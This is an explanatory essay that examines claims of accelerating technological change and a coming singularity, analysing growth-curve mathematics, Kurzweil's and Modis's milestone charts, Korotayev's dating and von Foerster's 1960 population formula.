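# Is accelerating technology turning humanity into a new species? The measurements, the forecasts and the biology

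## The claim, its steps, and what acceleration means

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves at an increasing pace, so that each century, and lately each decade, brings more change than the one before. Historians, mathematicians and inventors have argued for versions of it for more than a hundred years. The boldest version holds that as technology speeds up, people come to depend on it and join it to their bodies, until the resulting beings no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*. Many writers call the turning point "the singularity", a term from mathematics for a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value.

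Evidence for one part of this claim is often no evidence for another. Economic historians can measure whether technology has sped up, but their figures have no bearing on whether two populations belong to one species, which is a matter for evolutionary biology. Written out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Technological change is accelerating.
2. The acceleration will last.
3. It will change what human beings are.
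4. The change will amount to a new species.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) treated the related idea of machine superintelligence in the same way. He set out the argument as a series of premises so that a critic has to say which one they deny and what denying it commits them to. The premises run from machines as intelligent as people, to machines more intelligent than any person, to machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless war, a deliberate ban or something else stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones.

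### Why the premises need separate verdicts

Each premise can be true while the next is false. Acceleration can be real and still end, as it did for world population. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that the population's annual growth rate rose over most of the past two thousand years and peaked at 2.1% in 1970. An observer in 1970 could have proved the acceleration and still have been wrong to forecast another decade of it.

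Lasting acceleration, in turn, need not change people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) described a future without minds greater than human, in which progress would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". People in that world would own extraordinary things but have the same kind of bodies and brains as their grandparents. The premise about human beings holds only if people gain new capacities of body or mind, or lose old ones; new possessions or habits are not enough.

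A deep change in people would not by itself create a new species. Suppose everyone had an implant that tripled their memory. Babies would still be born without it, and people could still have children together as before. Biologists' best-known definition of a species depends on which organisms can breed with each other, so by that definition humanity would not have split. People with the implants might count as "posthuman", meaning beings whose capacities far exceed what any human can reach without new technology, but they would still be *Homo sapiens*.

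The later steps could also happen without the earlier ones. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a simple model, credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that involves no acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line from a very low start. For a long time observers notice little, because they judge differences near the human level much more finely than differences far below it. Then machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising, so steady progress causes a great upheaval. Likewise, a population could become a new species through long isolation, without any technology. Refuting one premise therefore defeats the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

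Even a reader who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that they are all true at about 41%, because the probabilities multiply.

The premise that the acceleration will last also needs a time limit before anyone can judge it, since "for ever" is almost certainly false for anything that uses up resources. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light can reach only a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Steady percentage growth outruns any cube, so growth in material things must eventually slow down. Sandberg thinks the case is less clear for knowledge and culture. Physics caps the information that a region can hold, but the cap for an object of one kilogram and one metre is about 10^43 bits, which leaves a great deal of room. The argument about species needs the acceleration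 to last only long enough to alter human beings.

### The idea from Adams to Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams wrote an early version of the claim in 1904, in the chapter *A Law of Acceleration* (Standard Ebooks). He measured progress by coal, and roughly estimated that the usable power from the world's output doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He compared this with ocean steamers. An Atlantic steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which he considered accurate enough. This check is weaker than it looks, because Adams calculated the 1835 figure from the ten-year rule itself and did not compare it with a measured engine.

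A larger difficulty with his law is that a quantity that doubles every ten years grows at a constant rate of about 7% a year. To find a change of pace, Adams had to go back before 1800, where he had no statistics, so he assumed a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century. He thought the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. He may well have been right that the eighteenth century moved more slowly than the nineteenth, but his step from steady growth to a law of acceleration was a guess. He did take seriously the ways the process might end. If the human mind behaved like an explosive, it would soon return to equilibrium, and if it behaved like a plant, it would reach its limits of growth. He concluded that one more generation at the existing pace "would require a new social mind".

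The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, a leading mathematician, about how technology and changes in the way people live were speeding up, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He gave no mechanism, date or data, and did not make clear how much of the wording was von Neumann's.

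Seven years later, the statistician Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the process an "intelligence explosion" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. In this version the machines change instead of people, who build the first one and then fall behind its successors.

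Vinge combined the two ideas. He took von Neumann's remark to be about ordinary progress, and considered greater-than-human minds the essence of the coming change. He listed four ways such minds might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, links to computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last two are relevant to the claim about a new species because they would alter people themselves. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and expected it within a few decades.

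The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a "law of accelerating returns" that covers both biological evolution and technology. He also went furthest in predicting how humans would change. TechTalks' critical essay *Is it time to retire futurism?* quotes his forecast that "there will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine".

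Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, among them accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, an intelligence explosion, and the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Chalmers separates a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and uses the word only for Good's intelligence explosion. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to beginners, notes that some versions involve exponential growth, some double-exponential and some hyperbolic. Whether there is any acceleration to explain depends on which of these curves is meant.

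### Three senses of "accelerating"

In the weakest sense, a quantity accelerates when it gains more each year than it did the year before. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10, then 10.5, then 11 is accelerating in this sense. But its growth rate, which is each year's gain divided by the level at the start of that year, falls from 10% to 9.5% to 9.1%.

Acceleration in the strict sense means that the growth rate itself rises. For example, a quantity might grow by 1% a year, later by 2%, and later by 4%, so the time it needs to double gets shorter.

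Many popular arguments rely instead on shrinking gaps between milestones. Such gaps prove that the growth rate is rising if each milestone is double the last, but not if each adds a fixed amount. Johansen and Sornette list the years in which the world's population reached each new billion: 1804, 1927, 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999. The gaps are 123, 33, 14, 13 and 12 years, which looks like continuous acceleration. Part of the acceleration was real, since the population took 123 years to double from one billion to two but only 47 to double from two billion to four.

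The last three gaps shortened from 14 years to 13 to 12, but yearly growth fell from roughly 2.1% to 1.7% to 1.5%. The gaps could shorten while growth slowed because an extra billion is a third more people when there are three billion and only a fifth more when there are five. Even a population growing at a constant 2% a year would pass its billions at ever shorter intervals: 35 years from the first to the second, 20 to the third, then 15, 11 and 9.

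No scale measures how much progress separates the printing press from the telephone. A list of inventions or historical turning points therefore cannot by itself show whether the growth rate is rising or constant.

### The growth curves

A single family of equations covers most of the cases. Let x be the level of something, such as output or knowledge, and let dx/dt be its gain per unit of time. Suppose that the gain depends on the level already reached:

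dx/dt = a·x^p

Here a is a constant, and the power p measures how strongly past growth feeds new growth. With p = 0 the gain is the same every year. With p = 0.5 the level rises with the square of time, so yearly gains increase while the percentage growth rate falls. Sandberg points out that the equation's behaviour changes at p = 1.

At exactly p = 1 the growth is exponential. The gain is a fixed share of the level, and the solution is

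x(t) = x0·exp(a·t)

where x0 is the starting level. The doubling time is 0.693/a. At 2% a year it is close to 35 years, and it is 35 years in the first century, the tenth and the hundredth. Exponential growth gives enormous numbers in the end, and it involves no acceleration in the strict sense.

Above p = 1 the growth is hyperbolic. Write the power as 1+e, with e greater than zero:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

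Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^e, which rises as x rises. To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side and integrate:

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − a·e·t

The left-hand side is one over a power of x, and the right-hand side falls steadily towards zero. It gets there at a definite time,

t* = 1/(a·e·x0^e)

and when one over a power of x is zero, x is infinite. This is the singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential curve reaches every finite level sooner or later and never reaches infinity, whereas a hyperbolic one does so on a date that anyone can calculate from the starting level and the two constants.

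On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 1/2^e times as long as the one before, so with e = 1 it takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5. The infinite sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … equals 80, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings by year 80. The table compares this curve with steady growth of 2% a year, both starting from a level of 1.

| Year | Level at a constant 2% a year | Level on the hyperbolic curve | Growth rate on the hyperbolic curve |
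|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 3.3 | 4 | 5% |
| 70 | 4.0 | 8 | 10% |
| 75 | 4.4 | 16 | 20% |
| 79 | 4.8 | 80 | 100% |
| 80 | 4.9 | infinite | infinite |

For the first fifty years the hyperbolic curve lies below the exponential one. Nearly all of its growth comes in the last ten years, so someone with data only up to year 40 would have seen one doubling and little unusual.

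Chalmers reports the same arithmetic in an argument about AI, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Yudkowsky put into a few lines in 1996. In the argument, computers double in speed every two years. Once machines as capable as people do the design work, a machine running twice as fast does two years of thinking in one calendar year, and the next machine does it in six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to 4 years. The conclusion depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, for ever, which a sceptic should question.

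Johansen and Sornette stress that any positive e, however small, leads to infinity at a finite date. This is correct but can mislead, because the date may be very distant. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the curve reaches infinity in year 80 when e = 1, about year 137 when e = 0.5, near year 600 when e = 0.1, and near year 5,800 when e = 0.01. Over any period that concerns a living person, that last curve is practically an exponential. The size of e therefore matters far more than its sign, and historical data give only a poor estimate of its size.

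Output and knowledge cannot become infinite, so some growth theorists rule out powers above 1 from the start. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the present without holding for all time. The curve may fit well for centuries, until some neglected factor takes over near the end. Johansen and Sornette similarly read the date t* as the sign of an abrupt change from one regime to another. On that reading, the formula must fail by t*, but it does not predict what comes next, which could be a collapse, a plateau or a leap.

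Double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially over time, lies between the two curves. In Sandberg's restatement of Kurzweil's law, the "second level" of growth has this form because successful technologies attract more resources. This growth accelerates in the strict sense but doesn't become infinite at any finite date. If the rate again starts at 1.25% a year and doubles every 40 years, then in year 80 it is 5% and the level is just under 9 times its starting value, whereas the hyperbolic curve has become infinite by then.

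Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is nearly 1 and x grows exponentially at the rate r. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Yearly gains peak when x reaches half of K, the inflexion point, and then shrink. The percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, at first too slowly to notice. Populations in a closed space behave roughly like this, and Sandberg points out that knowledge might too, if the universe holds a finite number of useful facts and the remaining ones get harder to find.

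The main reply to anyone who expects every growth curve to flatten is that ceilings can move. Johansen and Sornette start from a logistic equation for population and let the ceiling rise as people invent farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If the ceiling rises faster than the population, the term that slows growth drops out, the growth rate comes to depend on a power of the population, and the logistic equation becomes the hyperbolic one. People who expect a plateau and people who expect runaway growth therefore disagree largely about whether inventions raise the limits faster than growth uses them up.

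### Telling the curves apart

Growth is usually plotted on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Exponential growth gives a straight line, acceleration in the strict sense gives a line that bends upwards, and a logistic curve bends downwards. To test for a hyperbola, Johansen and Sornette guess the date t*, plot the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of the years remaining, and look for a straight line. They turned to this method because fitting the date and the power together gave many different answers whose errors differed by at most a few percent.

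No such test can distinguish the early part of a logistic curve from an exponential. The logistic curve falls below the exponential with the same start by a percentage almost equal to the share of its ceiling already reached, so the gap is about 1% at 1% of the ceiling and about 5% at 5%. Estimates of past output, or of anything else that historians reconstruct, have larger errors than that. Early data also contain almost no information about where the ceiling lies, because a curve that will stop at a hundred times the present level looks the same today as one that will stop at ten thousand times. A long run of exponential growth is therefore only weak evidence against a limit.

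Authors often support their chosen curve with a high R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, with 1 a perfect fit. This is weak evidence when the data rise steadily, because almost every rising curve captures most of the rise. Suppose a logistic process is measured without error from 1% to 50% of its ceiling. A straight line fitted to the logarithms, which is an exponential model, has an R² of about 0.995. Yet the process can double only once more, while the model predicts that it will keep doubling indefinitely.

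The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An exponential fitted to the first 60 years of the hyperbolic curve in the table scores about 0.97, but it puts the level in year 80 at roughly 5, when the true curve is infinite. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their size. If the data lie above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle, growth is faster than exponential. The reverse pattern points to a slowdown. The best test is to fit the curve to early data and score it on later years.

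Some writers on the singularity place the present at the "knee of the curve", the bend where slow growth turns explosive. Kurzweil used the phrase in 1999, but TechTalks correctly objects that an exponential function has no such point. Moving along an exponential curve by a given number of years always multiplies its value by the same factor, so each stretch of the curve is an enlarged copy of the one before. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the chart. If a chart shows 350 years of growth at 2% a year, the curve looks nearly flat until about a century before the right-hand edge, then rises steeply. If the chart is extended to 700 years, the value at year 350 is only a thousandth of the chart's height, and the steep rise seems to begin around year 600. A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, year 80 in the worked example, which stays the same at any scale.

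## Milestone lists: Kurzweil's chart and the case against it

People who argue that progress has sped up over the very long run usually list the major turning points in the history of life and technology and point to the shrinking gaps between them. Kurzweil's chart is the best-known version of this argument, and he uses it to illustrate a general law.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats biological evolution and technology as one process in which the results of each stage help produce the next. Cells came first, and DNA later stored the results of evolutionary experiments in digital form. Eventually a species with reason and an opposable thumb began to make tools, and people have used each generation of tools to make the next. Because better tools make the next stage arrive sooner, Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress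 itself grows exponentially. Successful technologies also attract more investment, which raises the growth rate further.

Kurzweil accepts that every technology runs into a limit. He calls a method of solving a problem a "paradigm", which gives exponential growth until its potential runs out and a different method takes over. His main example is computing, where mechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The growth rate of a measurable quantity was itself rising, which is acceleration in the strict sense.

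He then makes the much wider claim that the rate of paradigm shifts in technology as a whole doubles every ten years, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives about that figure, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and a total of 20,460 after ten. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The bigger problem is that Kurzweil has a measured doubling time for computing, but his main evidence for a ten-year doubling in technology as a whole is a list of milestones.

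### How the chart works

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, traces one version of the chart to a list by the physicist Theodore Modis. Anyone can rebuild it in three steps:

1. List the events, with the number of years before the present at which each one happened.
2. For each event, work out how many years passed before the next one.
3. Plot each event as a point, with its age on the horizontal axis and the wait for the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic.

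The table shows the first two steps for some of the milestones in Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, which counts years back from 2000.

| Milestone | Age in years | Wait for the next milestone | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lines separate | 5,100,000 | 2,900,000 | 57% |
| *Homo sapiens* emerges | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
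| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Radio, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

In every row but the last, the wait is roughly half the age. Points like these lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kurzweil argues that the line shows that change has sped up continuously for billions of years, and that biology and technology belong to the same process.

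However, the line on Kurzweil's chart does not fit his description of it. He calls the acceleration exponential, with the rate doubling every ten years. If that had always been true, the wait between events would double with each decade further back. A wait of five years in 2000 would imply one of about five million years in 1800, but the wait on his list is a little over a century. A straight line on this chart means that the rate of events doubles each time the time remaining until some date halves. Korotayev points out that this pattern is hyperbolic.

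Kurzweil does not use the chart to find such a date. In a 2005 exchange in the *Washington Monthly*, he said that the plot shows only past acceleration and that it is "not valid to extend the line", because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument for the date of the singularity and finds that the argument depends mostly on forecasts of computer hardware.

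### An artefact of distance

Six events that happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago are separated by waits of 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each wait is 90% of the age of the event before it, so plotting each wait against that age gives an exactly straight line. If the pattern continues, the next event came one year ago, the next five weeks ago and the next four days ago, with infinitely many turning points before today.

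Such a list could come equally well from a history that sped up tenfold at each step or from one that did not speed up at all. Suppose a turning point happened every ten years throughout the million years. There would be nine in the stretch from 100 to 10 years ago and 90,000 in the stretch from 1,000,000 to 100,000 years ago. A compiler who picks one event from each stretch ends up with the same six dates. Readers cannot use the chart to tell the two cases apart, because it contains only the events somebody chose to list.

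People may well choose milestones in a way that makes history appear to accelerate. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber noticed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within a few decades, and asked whether this was a by-product of how people remember. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggested that individuals and history books may give equal space to adjacent periods, although each period is several times longer than the one after it. For example, one chapter might cover the past decade, another the century before that, and another the thousand years before that. He thought this might explain why there have always been prophets who believed the end was near.

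Modis has the same doubt about his own data. He recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook or the Internet was. He thinks fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. He repeated the passage in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he says he kept it in the original chapter over the editor's vehement objections.

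The writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Technium*, an online book in progress, and claims that any chart with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity "now". This is too strong, because a list with one event every 50 years would give a flat line. But Kelly is right that the method is heavily biased. The wait from one event to the next cannot be longer than the first event's age, because the next event has already happened. All the points therefore lie below a diagonal, and on a chart that covers ten billion years they have to be extremely far below it before the eye notices. For 27 dates drawn uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale between ten billion years ago and five years ago, a straight line through the resulting chart would typically have an R² of about 0.97.

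In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil explained that he compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see, and does not mean a point of infinity. This answers the objection about infinite progress, but not the possibility that the list thins out because of the person who made it.

If distance produces the pattern, the date will move with the compiler. A monk in the year 1000 who remembered events 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years before his own time would get the same straight line and a singularity in the year 1000. This suggests several ways to answer the objection:

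- Compare lists that people drew up in different centuries. A real singularity has a fixed date, so older lists should give roughly the same one as newer lists.
- Fix a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates, and apply it equally to the Stone Age and the twentieth century.
- Replace events with quantities that somebody recorded at the time or can reconstruct from physical evidence.
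- Predict the next milestones and wait.

Modis's list allows a rough substitute for comparing old and new lists. The two waits between three consecutive milestones show the factor by which the waits are shrinking, and if later waits keep shrinking by that factor, we can calculate when they would shrink to nothing.

| Milestones used | Year in which the waits reach zero |
|---|---|
| Writing, Greek democracy, fall of Rome | about 1235 |
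| Greek democracy, fall of Rome, Renaissance | about 9900 |
| Fall of Rome, Renaissance, Industrial Revolution | about 1950 |
| Renaissance, Industrial Revolution, electricity | about 1980 |
| Industrial Revolution, electricity, transistor | about 1985 |
| Electricity, transistor, Internet | about 2400 |

Fits to the whole list give steadier dates than a fit to only three points, but those dates still depend almost entirely on the last few milestones, where the compiler's judgement matters most. An event five million years ago is about as far from a singularity in 2030 as from one in 3030, so it barely narrows down the date.

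### Modis's milestones and his two forecasts

Modis began with an unusually large collection of 302 events. He describes them as thirteen independent timelines of the most significant turning points in the evolution of the universe, but later in the same chapter he says that only twelve of fifteen were independent. One of the others had no dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Both relied heavily on the twelve independent timelines. He also admits that some sources were weak, including a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one timeline, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole span with dates.

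He then sorted the events into time buckets on a logarithmic scale and treated each cluster as one milestone, which left 28. This makes a straight line more likely, because such buckets are a few years wide near the present and hundreds of millions of years wide in the deep past. One of his milestones contains the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, while the twentieth century has separate milestones for electricity, the transistor and the Internet.

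To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that all milestones are about equally important. The change is then a constant divided by the time until the next milestone, so a shorter time counts as a larger change. This method depends entirely on the assumption of equal importance, which cannot be tested with the data.

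He fitted two curves to the results. In one, change grows by the same factor with every milestone. In the other, it follows the "life cycle" of a logistic curve, which rises in the same way at first, then peaks and declines. The two make very different forecasts:

| Next milestones | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
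| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Under the exponential fit, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. This happens because Modis measures growth per milestone instead of per year, so his "exponential" is a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time.

The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Modis calls this a weak argument. The better fit depends heavily on the latest wait, the 45 years from the transistor cluster to the Internet cluster, which is hardly shorter than the 50-year wait before it. If he had counted the personal computer as a separate milestone in about 1977, the last two waits would have been 27 and 18 years, and the acceleration would have appeared to continue.

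The trends' forecasts are more informative than how well they fit past milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis revisited the question with twenty more years of data. The exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. The logistic trend still puts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He concluded that the idea of a singularity is unnecessary.

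The failure of the exponential forecast is good evidence against the exponential fit, though it depends on who judges what counts as a milestone. A defender could nominate the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models. Whether these belong on a list with the Industrial Revolution is the same kind of question as whether Facebook belongs on one with the Internet. The failure is weaker evidence for the logistic curve, which predicted only that no milestone would occur before 2033. Someone who attributes the pattern to fading memory would also have expected the exponential forecast to fail shortly after the list ended.

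Modis and Kurzweil also disagree about what short life cycles mean. Kurzweil expects each technology to follow an S-curve but says that the sequence of technologies continues to grow exponentially. Modis replies that the sequence also follows an S-curve. In his model, the individual curves last longest around the middle of the larger one and get shorter again as it nears its ceiling. If a loading dock worker saw the names on computer boxes change three times as often as they used to, Modis would conclude that the technology was about 87% exhausted, while Kurzweil would see a sign of acceleration.

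Kurzweil argues, in a reply printed with Modis's chapter, that Modis chose the wrong examples. Car deaths, AIDS cases and numbers of Internet users were never part of Kurzweil's law, which covers the price and capacity of information technology. Calculations per second per dollar had shown no slowdown, and he estimates that physics allows a further trillions-fold improvement. This is a fair reply for computing, but it narrows the law so that it no longer covers the Cambrian explosion or the invention of the wheel.

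Modis's own S-curves have a poor record where the ceiling was uncertain. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people and level off at 33%. He allowed that a new S-curve could follow after about a decade of slow growth, but more than half of humanity is online today.

### Korotayev, Panov and the date

The strongest reply to the charge of biased memory is that a second compiler, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, found the same pattern. He drew up a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at almost the same time as Modis. Korotayev asked both men and established that neither knew of the other's work, and he found no overlap in their sources. Modis used works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and 9 more were Russian translations. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and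 date on both lists.

Korotayev adopted a simplification from Panov and replaced each wait with its reciprocal, so that a wait of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 events a year. He then looked for the date that gave the best fit between the rate and the number of years remaining. For Modis's list, in the version that Kurzweil used, the result is

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. For Panov's list it is 1.886/(2027 − t). Both have an R² of about 0.999. In round numbers, there was one major shift per century about 200 years before the date, one per millennium 2,000 years before it, and one per billion years 2 billion years before it. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones, and took the lists seriously only after he saw how closely the two equations agreed.

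The formula also shows why a ten-year doubling could look right to Kurzweil in 2001. The year 2029 was 28 years away, so the next doubling of the rate would take 14 years, compared with 28 for the previous one.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Using independent sources removes the quirks of a single author but not a bias that everyone shares, and both men were looking back from the same few years around 2000. Any list whose entries are spread evenly on a logarithmic time scale gives an exponent close to 1, the result Korotayev finds most striking. The numerator mostly reflects how many entries the compiler allowed for each tenfold stretch of time. The remaining result is the date, which in both cases falls within thirty years of when the list was compiled.

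Other dates in this literature also tend to fall close to when their authors were writing. Korotayev reports that Panov, using a different method on his own list, got 2004. Sergey Grinchenko, who published in 2001, got 1981. Henry Adams made two calculations in 1909. One gave 1921, and the other gave 2025, which doesn't fit the pattern.

Korotayev, like Johansen and Sornette, reads the 2029 singularity as the end of a regime, not as a date when anything becomes infinite, and he adds that the slowdown starts a few decades earlier. He reasons by analogy with world population, which followed a formula of the same shape, with a singularity in late 2026, until growth left the curve in the early 1970s. On this view, the development of complexity on Earth has passed, or is now passing, an inflexion point, after which its pace will fall for a long time. Korotayev can therefore agree with Kurzweil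 on nearly every point of the chart and still expect a slowdown where Kurzweil expects acceleration.

The argument from population is reasonable but indirect, because birth rates fell for reasons specific to families, which have no equivalent in the milestone list. The formula also does not indicate whether the hyperbola will fail because of a slowdown or because the list was misleading from the start.

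### A model of how inventions combine

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, try to explain the curve from the bottom up. They assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Suppose that M elements exist, and that a combination of i of them contributes α^i to the rate of innovation, where α lies between 0 and 1, so that larger combinations succeed less often. The contributions of all possible combinations add up to

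(1 + α)^M − 1

With three elements and α = 0.5, the three single elements contribute 1.5, the three pairs 0.75 and the triple 0.125, for a total of 2.375. A fourth element raises the total to 4.06. With many elements, each new one multiplies the rate by about 1 + α, so the waits between new elements shrink by a steady factor and the rate follows a hyperbola. The equation expresses Kurzweil's idea that each stage supplies the tools for the next.

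The model shows how real acceleration of this kind could happen. It can't show that it did happen, because Bellina and colleagues estimate α from the same two lists. Their dates differ again from the earlier ones:

| List | Who calculated the date | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis, exponential fit | about 2022 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058, plus or minus 18 years |
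| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016, plus or minus 3 years |

Part of the gap for Modis's list arises because Bellina and colleagues mistakenly count his ages back from 2020, when he counted them from 2000. This puts the arrival of the Internet in 2015. Counting from 2000 moves their 2058 date to 2038, and the next milestone, which they expect in about 2045, to about 2025.

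They also argue that the singularity results from treating time as continuous. Real events come one at a time, and an equation that moves forward in fixed steps of, say, a year always gives a finite number. That is true of fixed steps, but their milestone forecast moves from event to event, and each wait is about two thirds of the one before: 30 years, then 20, then 13, then 9. Even continued forever, these waits add up to only 88 years, so infinitely many milestones fall before about 2103 on their calendar. Their procedure therefore moves the singularity from 2058 to about 2103 instead of removing it.

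Their criticism of Korotayev's interpretation is stronger. The models contain no shortages, saturation or other limits, so they cannot predict a slowdown. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the date of the singularity is practically unrelated to any real constraint on growth. If so, the date marks neither a turning point nor an explosion.

They applied the same framework to data that do not depend on a choice of milestones. Their figures for world population and output grew faster than exponentially over much of the past thousand years. The number of US patents, which comes from official records, rose quickly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since then, with no singularity. Patents vary enormously in importance, so they are also an imperfect measure of progress, but they are the only one of these series that counts inventions directly.

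## World population and output as measures of acceleration

Population and economic output have definite sizes at every date, so they should give a fairer test of whether growth has sped up than a list of turning points, which depends on what its compiler chose to include. For most of history, however, scholars can only roughly estimate population and output.

### The doomsday formula

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Crowded animals multiply more slowly because they compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can do the opposite because they communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and fitted the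 result to 24 estimates covering about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the calendar year. The power is so close to 1 that the population doubles whenever the time remaining halves, which makes the curve hyperbolic. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) quotes the paper's most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

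The table compares the formula with the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above the formula |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% below |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 | 96% below |

World population stayed ahead of the forecast for three decades. In 1987, Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date.

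The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier, in the 1980s. The population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required only 1.6%. In the 1970s both figures were 1.9%. In the 1980s the formula required 2.4%, but the actual rate was 1.8%. By 1970 the population was above the formula's total, and that lead took about 25 years to disappear, so comparing only the totals hid the formula's failure. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14% a year.

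Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. Von Foerster's group had calculated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level for the population to stop growing, and proposed a control system, a "peoplo-stat", to achieve this. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Most of the fall came from families' own choices, though some governments, notably China's, imposed limits. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

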